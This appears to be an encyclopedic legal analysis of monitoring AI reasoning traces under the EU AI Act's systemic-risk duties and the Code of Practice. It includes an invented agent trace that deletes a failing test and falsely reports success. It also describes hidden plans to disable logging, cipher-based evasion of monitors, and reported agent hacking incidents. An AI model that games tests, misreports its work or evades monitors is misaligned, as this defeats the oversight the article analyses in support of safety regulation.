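# Monitoring of model reasoning under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

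## What reasoning monitoring is and how the EU rules are built

Reasoning monitoring means reading an AI model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, for signs of harmful or unauthorised behaviour. The chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Sometimes a person reads it, but more often an automated system does. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or an AI system escaping human control. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this.

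Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice explicitly requires a company to monitor its models' reasoning. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but names no technique. The Code's chapter on safety and security encourages reasoning monitoring in several places, mostly as an example of what a company might do. Companies that sign the Code must, however, give certain outside evaluators access to chains of thought and report certain facts about those chains of thought to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

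### How a model writes a trace and what a monitor does with it

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It adds each new token to the text so far, then processes the text again to produce the next one. Reasoning models get extra training. The developer sets them problems, lets them write at length, and rewards them when the final answer is right, a method called reinforcement learning. In the basic form of this method, nobody grades the working, or trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

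Models tend to work through hard tasks in the trace because of how the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, works. While a Transformer computes one token, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take. To use a late step's result in the lower layers again, the model has to write something down and read it back, much as a person does with long division on paper. Korbak and colleagues call this the "externalized reasoning property": for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and humans can by default understand what it writes there.

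A model's need for working memory follows from its architecture. Its habit of writing in a way humans can read comes from training on human text, and it could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the trace could omit some of it, including the incriminating part. On easier tasks a model doesn't need to write anything out but often does anyway, so a monitor can still catch some misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues consider this propensity a less robust basis for monitoring than necessity.

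An invented example shows what a monitor has to work with. A company sets an AI agent to repair a calendar program until all its tests pass, and the agent writes:

> The leap-year test still fails. Fixing the date parser means rewriting most of it. I have write access to the test file, so I could remove that test and everything would pass. I'll do that and report the bug as fixed.

The agent deletes the test and answers that all tests now pass. The answer alone suggests success, and the action log shows only an edit to a test file, which programmers routinely make for good reasons. The agent's motive appears only in the trace. An automated monitor, typically a second language model instructed on what to look for, receives the trace with other relevant information and flags it if it looks suspicious. The surrounding system can then block the edit, substitute a safer action or pass the case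 to a person. Blocking works only if the monitor reads the trace before the edit takes effect; a monitor that runs overnight can only detect the edit afterwards. The invented trace is not much blunter than real ones, since Korbak and colleagues cite traces with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Four terms, often confused, describe how good a trace is as evidence. *Monitorability* is how far a monitor can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It is high in the calendar example. *Faithfulness* is a more demanding standard: how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The agent may have deleted the test because its training had rewarded that trick many times, and the remark about rewriting the parser may have played no part. If so, the trace would be unfaithful as an explanation, but the monitor would still catch the deletion. *A Pragmatic Way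 to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness, but notes that how to measure it efficiently is an open problem.

*Legibility* is how easily a human can read and follow the trace. It helps, but a perfectly legible trace could discuss code style at length and never mention the deleted test. The same paper therefore proposes separate, easy-to-run measures of legibility and "coverage", which is roughly whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It also leaves open that an AI monitor might make sense of traces that no human can follow. So a rule that required legible reasoning would differ from one that required monitorable reasoning.

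*Latent reasoning* is reasoning that a model does in its internal states without writing it as text. Every model does a little of it to produce each token. New designs that do it at length are a concern because they might solve hard problems while leaving a monitor little or nothing to read.

### The 2025 position paper

The policy case for reasoning monitoring goes back to the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which appeared in the same month as the Code. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote in a personal capacity. Co-author Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter.

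They argue that traces are valuable because developers otherwise have little insight into what an AI agent is doing, and because the gravest harms probably require planning that passes through the chain of thought. In July 2025 they thought existing systems were probably not capable of a sophisticated cyberattack. A year later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had launched attacks on three organisations during testing. So the dangerous tasks they had in mind are no longer hypothetical. They left open whether such tasks always require reasoning that a monitor can see.

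The other part is that the opportunity is fragile. Readable traces depend on how companies happen to train models now, and Korbak and colleagues list several ways to lose them:

- Reinforcement learning at a larger scale, with rewards only for correct answers, may let the text drift away from legible English.
- A developer may start to grade the trace itself, to make it shorter or less offensive, and the model may then write what scores well, whatever it is doing underneath.
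- Pressure can leak in from elsewhere. The same weights may write both trace and answer, so training the answer to please can change the trace as well. If a developer uses a monitor to find and patch opportunities for cheating, run after run, the training may end up favouring whatever the monitor misses.
- A new architecture may move the reasoning into latent form.

They therefore advise developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they also think a developer might justifiably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made a model much better behaved.

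The paper does not propose legislation, and two of its cautions are in tension with the idea. It warns that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning directly. It also declines to recommend that companies show traces to users, because a company that fears legal or reputational trouble would be tempted to train the traces to "look safe", which could destroy what makes them useful. Showing traces to a regulator might well create the same temptation. The paper recommends monitoring only as an addition to other safety work, partly because a clean trace is weak evidence that a model is safe when the model could do the task without writing out its reasoning.

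### Mitigation, assessment and reporting

A reasoning trace can serve safety rules in three ways, and a duty to use it in one way does not imply a duty to use it in the others.

It can be part of a *mitigation*, which is what most people mean by reasoning monitoring. A monitor runs while the model works and flags or stops bad behaviour. In the calendar example, it blocks the edit to the test file.

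Reasoning traces can be used in an *assessment*, where evaluators test the model and read the traces to judge how dangerous it is. They might count how often the calendar agent cheats and check whether it does so deliberately or from confusion. Traces also help evaluators notice problems with a test. Korbak and colleagues mention memorised answers, bugs in the test software, and models recognising that they are being evaluated, which can change how they behave.

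It can also be the subject of a *report*, in which the provider tells the regulator something about the traces, for example that the latest version of the agent now deletes tests without first mentioning it in the trace. A company can owe such a report even if it runs no monitor in deployment, though it needs some way to find out what has changed.

The Commission has already shown interest in the last of these. In autumn 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Rapporteur.

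Commission officials have spoken of "monitoring" without singling out chains of thought. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they monitor a model once it is on the market, and that the Act obliges them to do so. A company can do much of that through incident logs and user complaints, without reading reasoning traces. In July an unnamed Commission official had said that the hacking incidents showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

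### A binding regulation and a voluntary Code

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. It sorts providers of general-purpose models into two groups, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) describes by training computation. Above 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a provider has duties on transparency and copyright. Above 10^25, the model counts as having systemic risk, and Article 55 adds duties to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSET's examples from mid-2025, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old models. A company that fails in its duties can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg.

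The Code spells out what adequate mitigation looks like in practice, which the Act leaves open. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission announcement in EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

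Sources describe the legal benefit of signing the Code differently. CSET refers to a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states only that providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance", and that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the matters in it. Signing has practical advantages either way. The Commission has said that for signatories it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

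The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign the Code may show compliance by other appropriate means. It should expect closer checks, at least according to *AI Act* (2025) by the French law firm UGGC Avocats.

This arrangement gives the Code's wording more weight than "voluntary" implies. Once a company has signed, the AI Office checks it against what the safety chapter says about chains of thought, so it matters a great deal whether a sentence there says "will" or "for example". For other companies, the same sentence is at most a guide, though CSET thinks it is a useful one because it indicates the depth and rigour that regulators may expect of companies that devise their own measures.

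The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from a year later, and it must wait until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

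### Who has signed the safety chapter

As of September 2026, the European Commission's list names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (31 July 2025) reported. That chapter, which deals with model reasoning, therefore has 22 signatories.

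The list has shrunk since April 2026, when the European Commission named 28 full signatories on the same page. Eight of them no longer appear, and one new name, AI Studio Delta, has been added. The Commission gives no reason on the page. None of the eight is a major model developer, so the change hardly affects the safety chapter, which in practice applies only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

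Meta, the most prominent company not to sign, announced its refusal on 18 July 2025 and was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. The European code that Meta reportedly accepted in August 2026 is a different one, on the transparency of AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) makes clear in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. TechInformed noted at the time that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the later one. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI or Google, but must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

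## Article 55 of the AI Act: a duty to mitigate that names no technique

Article 55 names a method for only one of its four duties, the duty to evaluate a model. That method is adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article names no method for the duty to mitigate, so any duty to read chains of thought would have to follow from general wording.

The scope of this duty depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on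 a model. A widely used model that cheats across many kinds of tasks and hides it might meet this definition, but an agent that deletes one failing test from a calendar program would not.

Recital 110 makes it easier to argue that such a model counts. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The risks that Recital 110 says deserve attention include chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent. Traces are most useful for problems of control, but the recital doesn't specify any tool for dealing with them.

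### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and cybersecurity

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If evaluators at the leading companies routinely read chains of thought, a provider that looks only at test scores may fall short of the state of the art. In the calendar example, only the trace could show that the agent deleted the test deliberately, or that it suspected it was being evaluated. But the protocols must also be standardised, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure monitorability, so a provider could reasonably argue that no standard protocol for reading traces exists yet.

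Point (a) also covers only model testing, and recital 114 emphasizes tests before a model first goes on the market. A provider could read every reasoning trace in those tests and none afterwards, and still satisfy point (a).

Point (b) provides the strongest basis for monitoring a model's reasoning. It obliges providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from a model's development, release or use. If a model's tendency to deceive is the source of a risk, the provider has to look for that tendency, and the reasoning trace is one of the few places where it may show. Recital 114 adds that providers should assess and mitigate risks continuously, and gives post-market monitoring as an example. This is the closest these provisions come to a duty to watch a model at work, though a provider can do that without reading the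 model's reasoning.

Point (c) requires a provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report "relevant information" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. A trace can be relevant information, since it may be the best evidence of why an agent acted as it did. But point (c) does not require providers to record traces or to keep them in case of an incident.

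It also assumes that the provider notices the incident. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Reasoning monitoring would help providers notice incidents, as would any other method of detecting them.

Point (d) covers the cybersecurity of the model and the hardware it runs on. Recital 115 mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get round safety measures. An agent that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server would pose a similar threat, and its reasoning trace might give early warning. But access controls and network logs address such threats more directly, so point (d) is a weak basis for a duty to read reasoning. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, as happened in the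 summer of 2026, the main question under Article 55 is whether the provider mitigated the risk under point (b), because point (d) does not protect outsiders from the model.

### A provider that never reads the reasoning

Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk, which it may do by limiting the tools a model can use, running agents in sealed environments, screening answers or not releasing the model. A provider therefore does not breach the article merely by ignoring its models' chains of thought. The Act does not define how much mitigation is enough. The Code does so for signatories by asking them to keep systemic risk acceptable.

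Such a provider takes on some legal risk. If one of its agents causes serious harm, the Commission will want to know whether the provider could have prevented it, and Article 101 allows fines even for negligent infringements. If the provider's servers held traces in which the agent spelled out its plan, and nobody had ever looked at them, the provider would have trouble showing that it had taken care, particularly if its competitors did look at theirs. It would have a better defence if it had tested its models and found their traces uninformative, or if it had other safeguards that should have stopped the agent. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, and the Commission has not yet published a decision that tests it.

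The open wording is an advantage when models rely on latent reasoning. A rule requiring providers to read chains of thought would have almost no effect on a model that writes none. The duty to mitigate would still apply to that model, and would arguably be harder to satisfy because the provider would have one fewer tool.

The disadvantage is the discretion Article 55 leaves to companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act relies heavily on industry self-governance, and that extensive provider discretion could dilute the constraints on agents. It also argues that the Act's framework suits AI systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release, and that regulators who check only intermittently lack the means to oversee agents that plan and adapt over long periods. The point about intermittent checks seems especially apt here, because between checks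 the AI Office depends on whatever monitoring the provider has chosen under Article 55.

### Showing compliance with or without the Code

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives the provider a "presumption of conformity", but only to the extent that the standard covers those duties.

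The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which largely settles the disagreement over what companies gain by signing the Code. CSET overstates the benefit, and the Commission's more modest wording is right.

A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, and the Act does not define "adequate". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that the provider could meet this burden with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code.

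In a gap analysis, a company such as Meta would have to compare its measures with the Code's list of mitigations, which includes transparent reasoning as an example. It would not have to adopt that example, but it would have to explain how it addresses the same risk, and probably support this with evidence. If it says that action logs are enough, the AI Office could reasonably ask how often those logs reveal misbehaviour by an agent whose individual actions all look routine. Without an answer, the company would struggle to show that its means are adequate. It also has to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary" under Article 53(3), whether or not it has signed the Code.

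### Whether the Commission could order it in a single case

The Commission can probably require an individual company to monitor its models' reasoning, but its powers to do so are narrower than press accounts suggest. Those powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the Commission's consolidated text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask whether and how the provider monitors chains of thought, and what it has found. The provider must supply the information, and the Commission may fine it under Article 101 if its reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A provider that falsely tells the Commission it monitors reasoning could therefore be fined, even if it had no duty to monitor.

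The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the Commission obtains, including trade secrets. That eases one worry in the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, that companies required to show their reasoning traces will train them to look harmless. Keeping the traces from the public reduces the risk to a company's reputation, but not the legal risk, because the Commission can still read them and impose fines.

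Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to assess compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

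*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, specifies what the access can include. It may extend to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to inspecting and modifying "the system state" while someone interacts with the model. It may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation does not mention chains of thought, but if a company's engineers can see raw traces, the Commission can request the same access and could read reasoning that the provider has never checked. Such an evaluation would show the model's reasoning only during the tests, so it could not replace a monitor that runs every day.

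**Mitigation requests.** The first paragraph of Article 93 allows three kinds of request, all of them only "where necessary and appropriate":

- Under point (a), a provider may have to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. These cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Article 55 is missing from this point.
- Under point (b), a provider may have to implement mitigation measures, but only if the AI Office has first evaluated the model under Article 92 and the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide systemic risk.
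- Under point (c), a provider may have to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises Article 93 as a power to make providers catch up on their duties, among other things. That is true of the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which point (a) of Article 93 covers. Before the Commission can use Article 93 to require mitigation, it must evaluate the model and find something seriously worrying. It cannot use point (a) to demand reasoning monitoring just because it thinks a company's mitigations under Article 55 are weak. At most, it could use that point to demand fuller technical documentation, which has to describe how the provider tested the model.

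Suppose the AI Office evaluates a coding agent and finds traces in which it repeatedly plans to evade the provider's safeguards, though its visible actions show no sign of this. If the possible harm is large enough, that would meet the condition in point (b). Article 93 does not prevent the Commission from naming reasoning monitoring as the measure it wants, but does not expressly let it choose the technique either. The provider would probably appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law, and offer a different safeguard that it considers equally effective. Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that fails to comply can be fined.

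A negotiated outcome seems more likely. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider then offers to implement mitigations, the Commission can make those commitments binding by decision and close the matter. A company that offered to monitor reasoning would then have a specific legal duty to do so, although no general rule imposes one. The Commission would also have a strong bargaining position, because point (c) allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without the evaluation that point (b) requires.

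In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures on a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation lists keeping a model off the market as one example, not as a limit, so an order to monitor reasoning is at least conceivable. However, Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not grant this power, and a provider might challenge it on that ground.

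Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing a measure under Article 93, or refusing access to a model. It can therefore fine a breach of Article 55 without first evaluating the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

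A fine would not in itself oblige a company to adopt any particular technique. The Commission's reasons for the fine might have more effect, since other providers would read them to learn what it considers inadequate. The Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount. This gives some legal support to the expectation that signatories will receive smaller fines, although a signatory that had broken its commitments might not benefit.

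### What the Commission has done so far

All the formal steps known by early December 2026 were requests for information, so the conditions in Article 93 remain untested.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because the press had reported the requests by 26 August.

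According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests for information. One concerned security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring of models once they are on the market. The other concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If that is right, the figure of 30 companies in most news reports is a poor guide to how many had to answer questions on safety. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) noted that the Commission would not name the recipients.

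The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, but said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. On 11 September he said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though nothing in Cornelißen's article suggests that this was a formal evaluation under Article 92.

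In October the focus moved to the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations. According to a Euronews report, both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relays that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without having verified it. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen explained that the incident reports received so far had not given the Commission the whole picture. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, but no larger outlet appears to have confirmed the date.

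None of these reports mentions a question specifically about chains of thought, though a company could bring them up when it answers the questions about monitoring models on the market. The Commission may also have raised the subject less formally, in exchanges that might not be public. It has held technical compliance dialogues with companies since 2025. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says that the Commission may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. If the AI Office now expects the leading companies to monitor reasoning, it most likely told them in these dialogues.

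The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether Article 55 applies during testing at all. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model partly supports them, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But point (b) of Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's unnamed sources likewise say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a provider could leave every trace from its pre-release tests unread without breaching the duty to mitigate.

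## Measure 5.1 of the Code: reasoning transparency as an example of a safety mitigation

A company that signs the Code accepts a more definite duty to mitigate than the one in Article 55. Under Commitment 5, it must implement "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle" so that the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. The only measure under this commitment, Measure 5.1, adds that the mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues mention jailbreaking, where someone words a prompt to get around a model's safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone retrains the model to remove that training. The company must also take into account how it releases and distributes the model.

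Measure 5.1 then gives eight examples of safety mitigations:

1. Filtering and cleaning training data, for instance data that might lead a model to write unfaithful chains of thought.
2. Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs.
3. Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.
4. Giving access in stages, for instance to vetted users first.
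5. Offering tools that help others to mitigate the risks.
6. Techniques that provide strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour.
7. Techniques that help AI agents to operate safely alongside each other, such as tools for monitoring incidents.
8. "Other emerging safety mitigations", such as those for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, or for defending against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations.

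Examples 1 and 8 in Measure 5.1 mention chains of thought. A signatory that reads its models' reasoning can cite these examples in support, but they do not require signatories to read it.

### What the examples oblige a signatory to do

An "and/or" links the eight examples, so a signatory may use one, several or all of them. It may also use none if other safeguards make the risk acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise describes transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as something that appropriate mitigation "can include".

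The Code's glossary supports this reading. It defines whatever follows the word "including" as the minimum required. The robustness requirement is therefore compulsory, because "including" precedes it, while the eight mitigations are introduced with "Examples of safety mitigations are", which does not make them compulsory.

The drafters made the list of cybersecurity mitigations under Commitment 6 more binding than the list of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1. Signatories must implement security mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4, such as encrypting a model's parameters in transit. A signatory that departs from a listed technique must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the alternative to the AI Office. Under Measure 5.1, a signatory can leave out reasoning transparency without replacing it if its other mitigations are sufficient. It doesn't have to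 consider the examples first, whereas Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, requires signatories to take its examples into account.

A signatory that does choose reasoning monitoring takes on further duties. Under Appendix 3.3, it must test whether the monitor works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The more the signatory's case for releasing a model depends on the monitor, the more thorough these tests must be. The signatory must also describe the monitor and its limitations in its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues give the example that training a model on instances of undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to spot later.

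The monitor also has to be robust to attackers, who might instruct an agent to keep its plan out of the trace or to write it in a cipher that the monitor doesn't recognise. The release strategy matters even more. If a company publishes its model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without the monitor, so the company could hardly count the monitor as an appropriate mitigation for those copies.

### The two examples that mention chains of thought

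Example 1 concerns a model's training data. Suppose a developer trains the calendar agent on thousands of recorded coding sessions. In some, the written reasoning describes a careful repair, but the code deletes a test. The agent may learn from these sessions to write one thing and do another, so filtering them out removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning. The developer can do this before training, without reading anything the finished agent writes.

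Filtering a dataset would also leave other causes in place, because most of the pressures that Korbak and colleagues describe come from the rewards a model receives in reinforcement learning. The Code's classification of unfaithful traces as an "undesirable" propensity still matters, because a signatory that knowingly trained a model to write misleading reasoning would find it awkward to describe its mitigations as appropriate, even if it had never promised to monitor that reasoning.

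Example 8 comes closer to monitoring, but "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" is not the same as monitoring. Reasoning is transparent when someone who reads it can see what is going on. To achieve this, a company might keep the trace in plain language, avoid rewarding the model for how the trace looks, or check the trace against the model's internal computation. To monitor the reasoning, the company must also have a person or program examine it and ensure that any problems found lead to action.

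A company could therefore have transparency without a monitor, for example by storing readable traces that it never opens. It could also have a monitor with little transparency, if an automated system learned to flag suspicious traces that no human could follow. The glossary suggests that the drafters had the traces themselves in mind. Under "internal validity", a quality standard for model tests, it lists "transparency-increasing techniques" and gives the example of reasoning traces that are legible and representative of the model's inner workings. Traces can have both qualities even if nobody monitors them.

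The Code presents transparency as a mitigation, and a readable trace reduces risk only when somebody acts on what it contains. Example 8 therefore seems to require a reader, which is a reasonable objection to separating transparency from monitoring so sharply. But that reader could be a tester who studies a few hundred traces before the model's release, rather than a monitor that runs every time a customer uses the model.

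The second half of example 8, on defending against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations, arguably suits a reasoning monitor better. Suppose the calendar agent writes that it will switch off logging before it edits the test file. A monitor that catches this plan protects the logging system. An access control that stops the agent from changing the logging settings would also protect it, and a signatory would be free to choose that instead.

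### Whether a hidden chain of thought is an output

Example 2 is the only one of the eight that refers to monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. It covers a chain of thought that users never see only if that counts as an output, and the glossary does not define "output".

Technically, a hidden trace is an output. The model produces it in the same way as the answer, and the company's software then controls what the user sees. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) also treated reasoning as an output, and would have given evaluators access to "the model's inputs and outputs (including chain-of-thought reasoning)". The final Code keeps part of this idea in Measure 7.3, on the contents of the Model Report, which counts "trajectories" among a model's outputs. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent did in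 a test, and it often contains the agent's reasoning.

Other passages suggest that the Code treats outputs and chains of thought as separate. Appendix 3.4, which lists what evaluators may need to see, names "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and "chains-of-thought" as different items. Measure 3.5 has one example about logging a model's inputs and outputs and another about hidden chains of thought. If "outputs" already covered the reasoning, the drafters would not have needed to mention chains of thought separately.

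Example 2 probably does cover hidden reasoning. The AI Office would have little reason to deny a signatory credit for a monitor just because it read the trace instead of the answer. The wording of Appendix 3.4 is only limited evidence against this reading. Logits, the numerical scores a model gives each possible next token before one is selected, are "raw" in a way that written text is not, so a chain of thought could be absent from the raw outputs and still be an ordinary output. Measure 3.5 is better evidence, but its example about hidden reasoning is mainly about what outsiders can't see, and listed examples often overlap.

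Classifying reasoning monitoring under example 2 would not make it a duty, because example 2 is only an example. Screening only users' prompts and final answers would also fit its wording. The classification still matters because the drafters described reasoning transparency as "emerging" but did not describe output monitoring that way. If reasoning monitoring belongs under example 2, a company can't dismiss it as experimental under the Code.

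### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code went through three public drafts. Participants could comment on the first until 28 November 2024 through the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). That draft covered safety and security mitigations together in Measure 12, according to the notes on changes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Some respondents wanted more detail about which safety mitigations the Code would require, and the drafters responded in December with the list that later became Measure 5.1. Their notes on this change do not mention chains of thought.

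| Version | Standard for safety mitigations | Status of the listed mitigations | Number listed | Mentions of chains of thought in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second draft, December 2024 | State-of-the-art and proportional to the risks | Signatories "are encouraged to consider" them | 6 | None |
| Third draft, March 2025 | State-of-the-art and proportionate | Signatories "shall, as necessary" implement mitigations "such as" these | 7 | None |
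| Final text, July 2025 | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust | Examples | 8 | 2 |

In December 2024, the measures on post-release monitoring and evaluator access did not mention chains of thought either. The drafters wrote that they preferred a list of suggestions because technical risk mitigation had few established solutions, and a fixed set of requirements might become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". That concern applies particularly to reasoning monitoring, because providers may be tempted to train models to produce traces that look safe.

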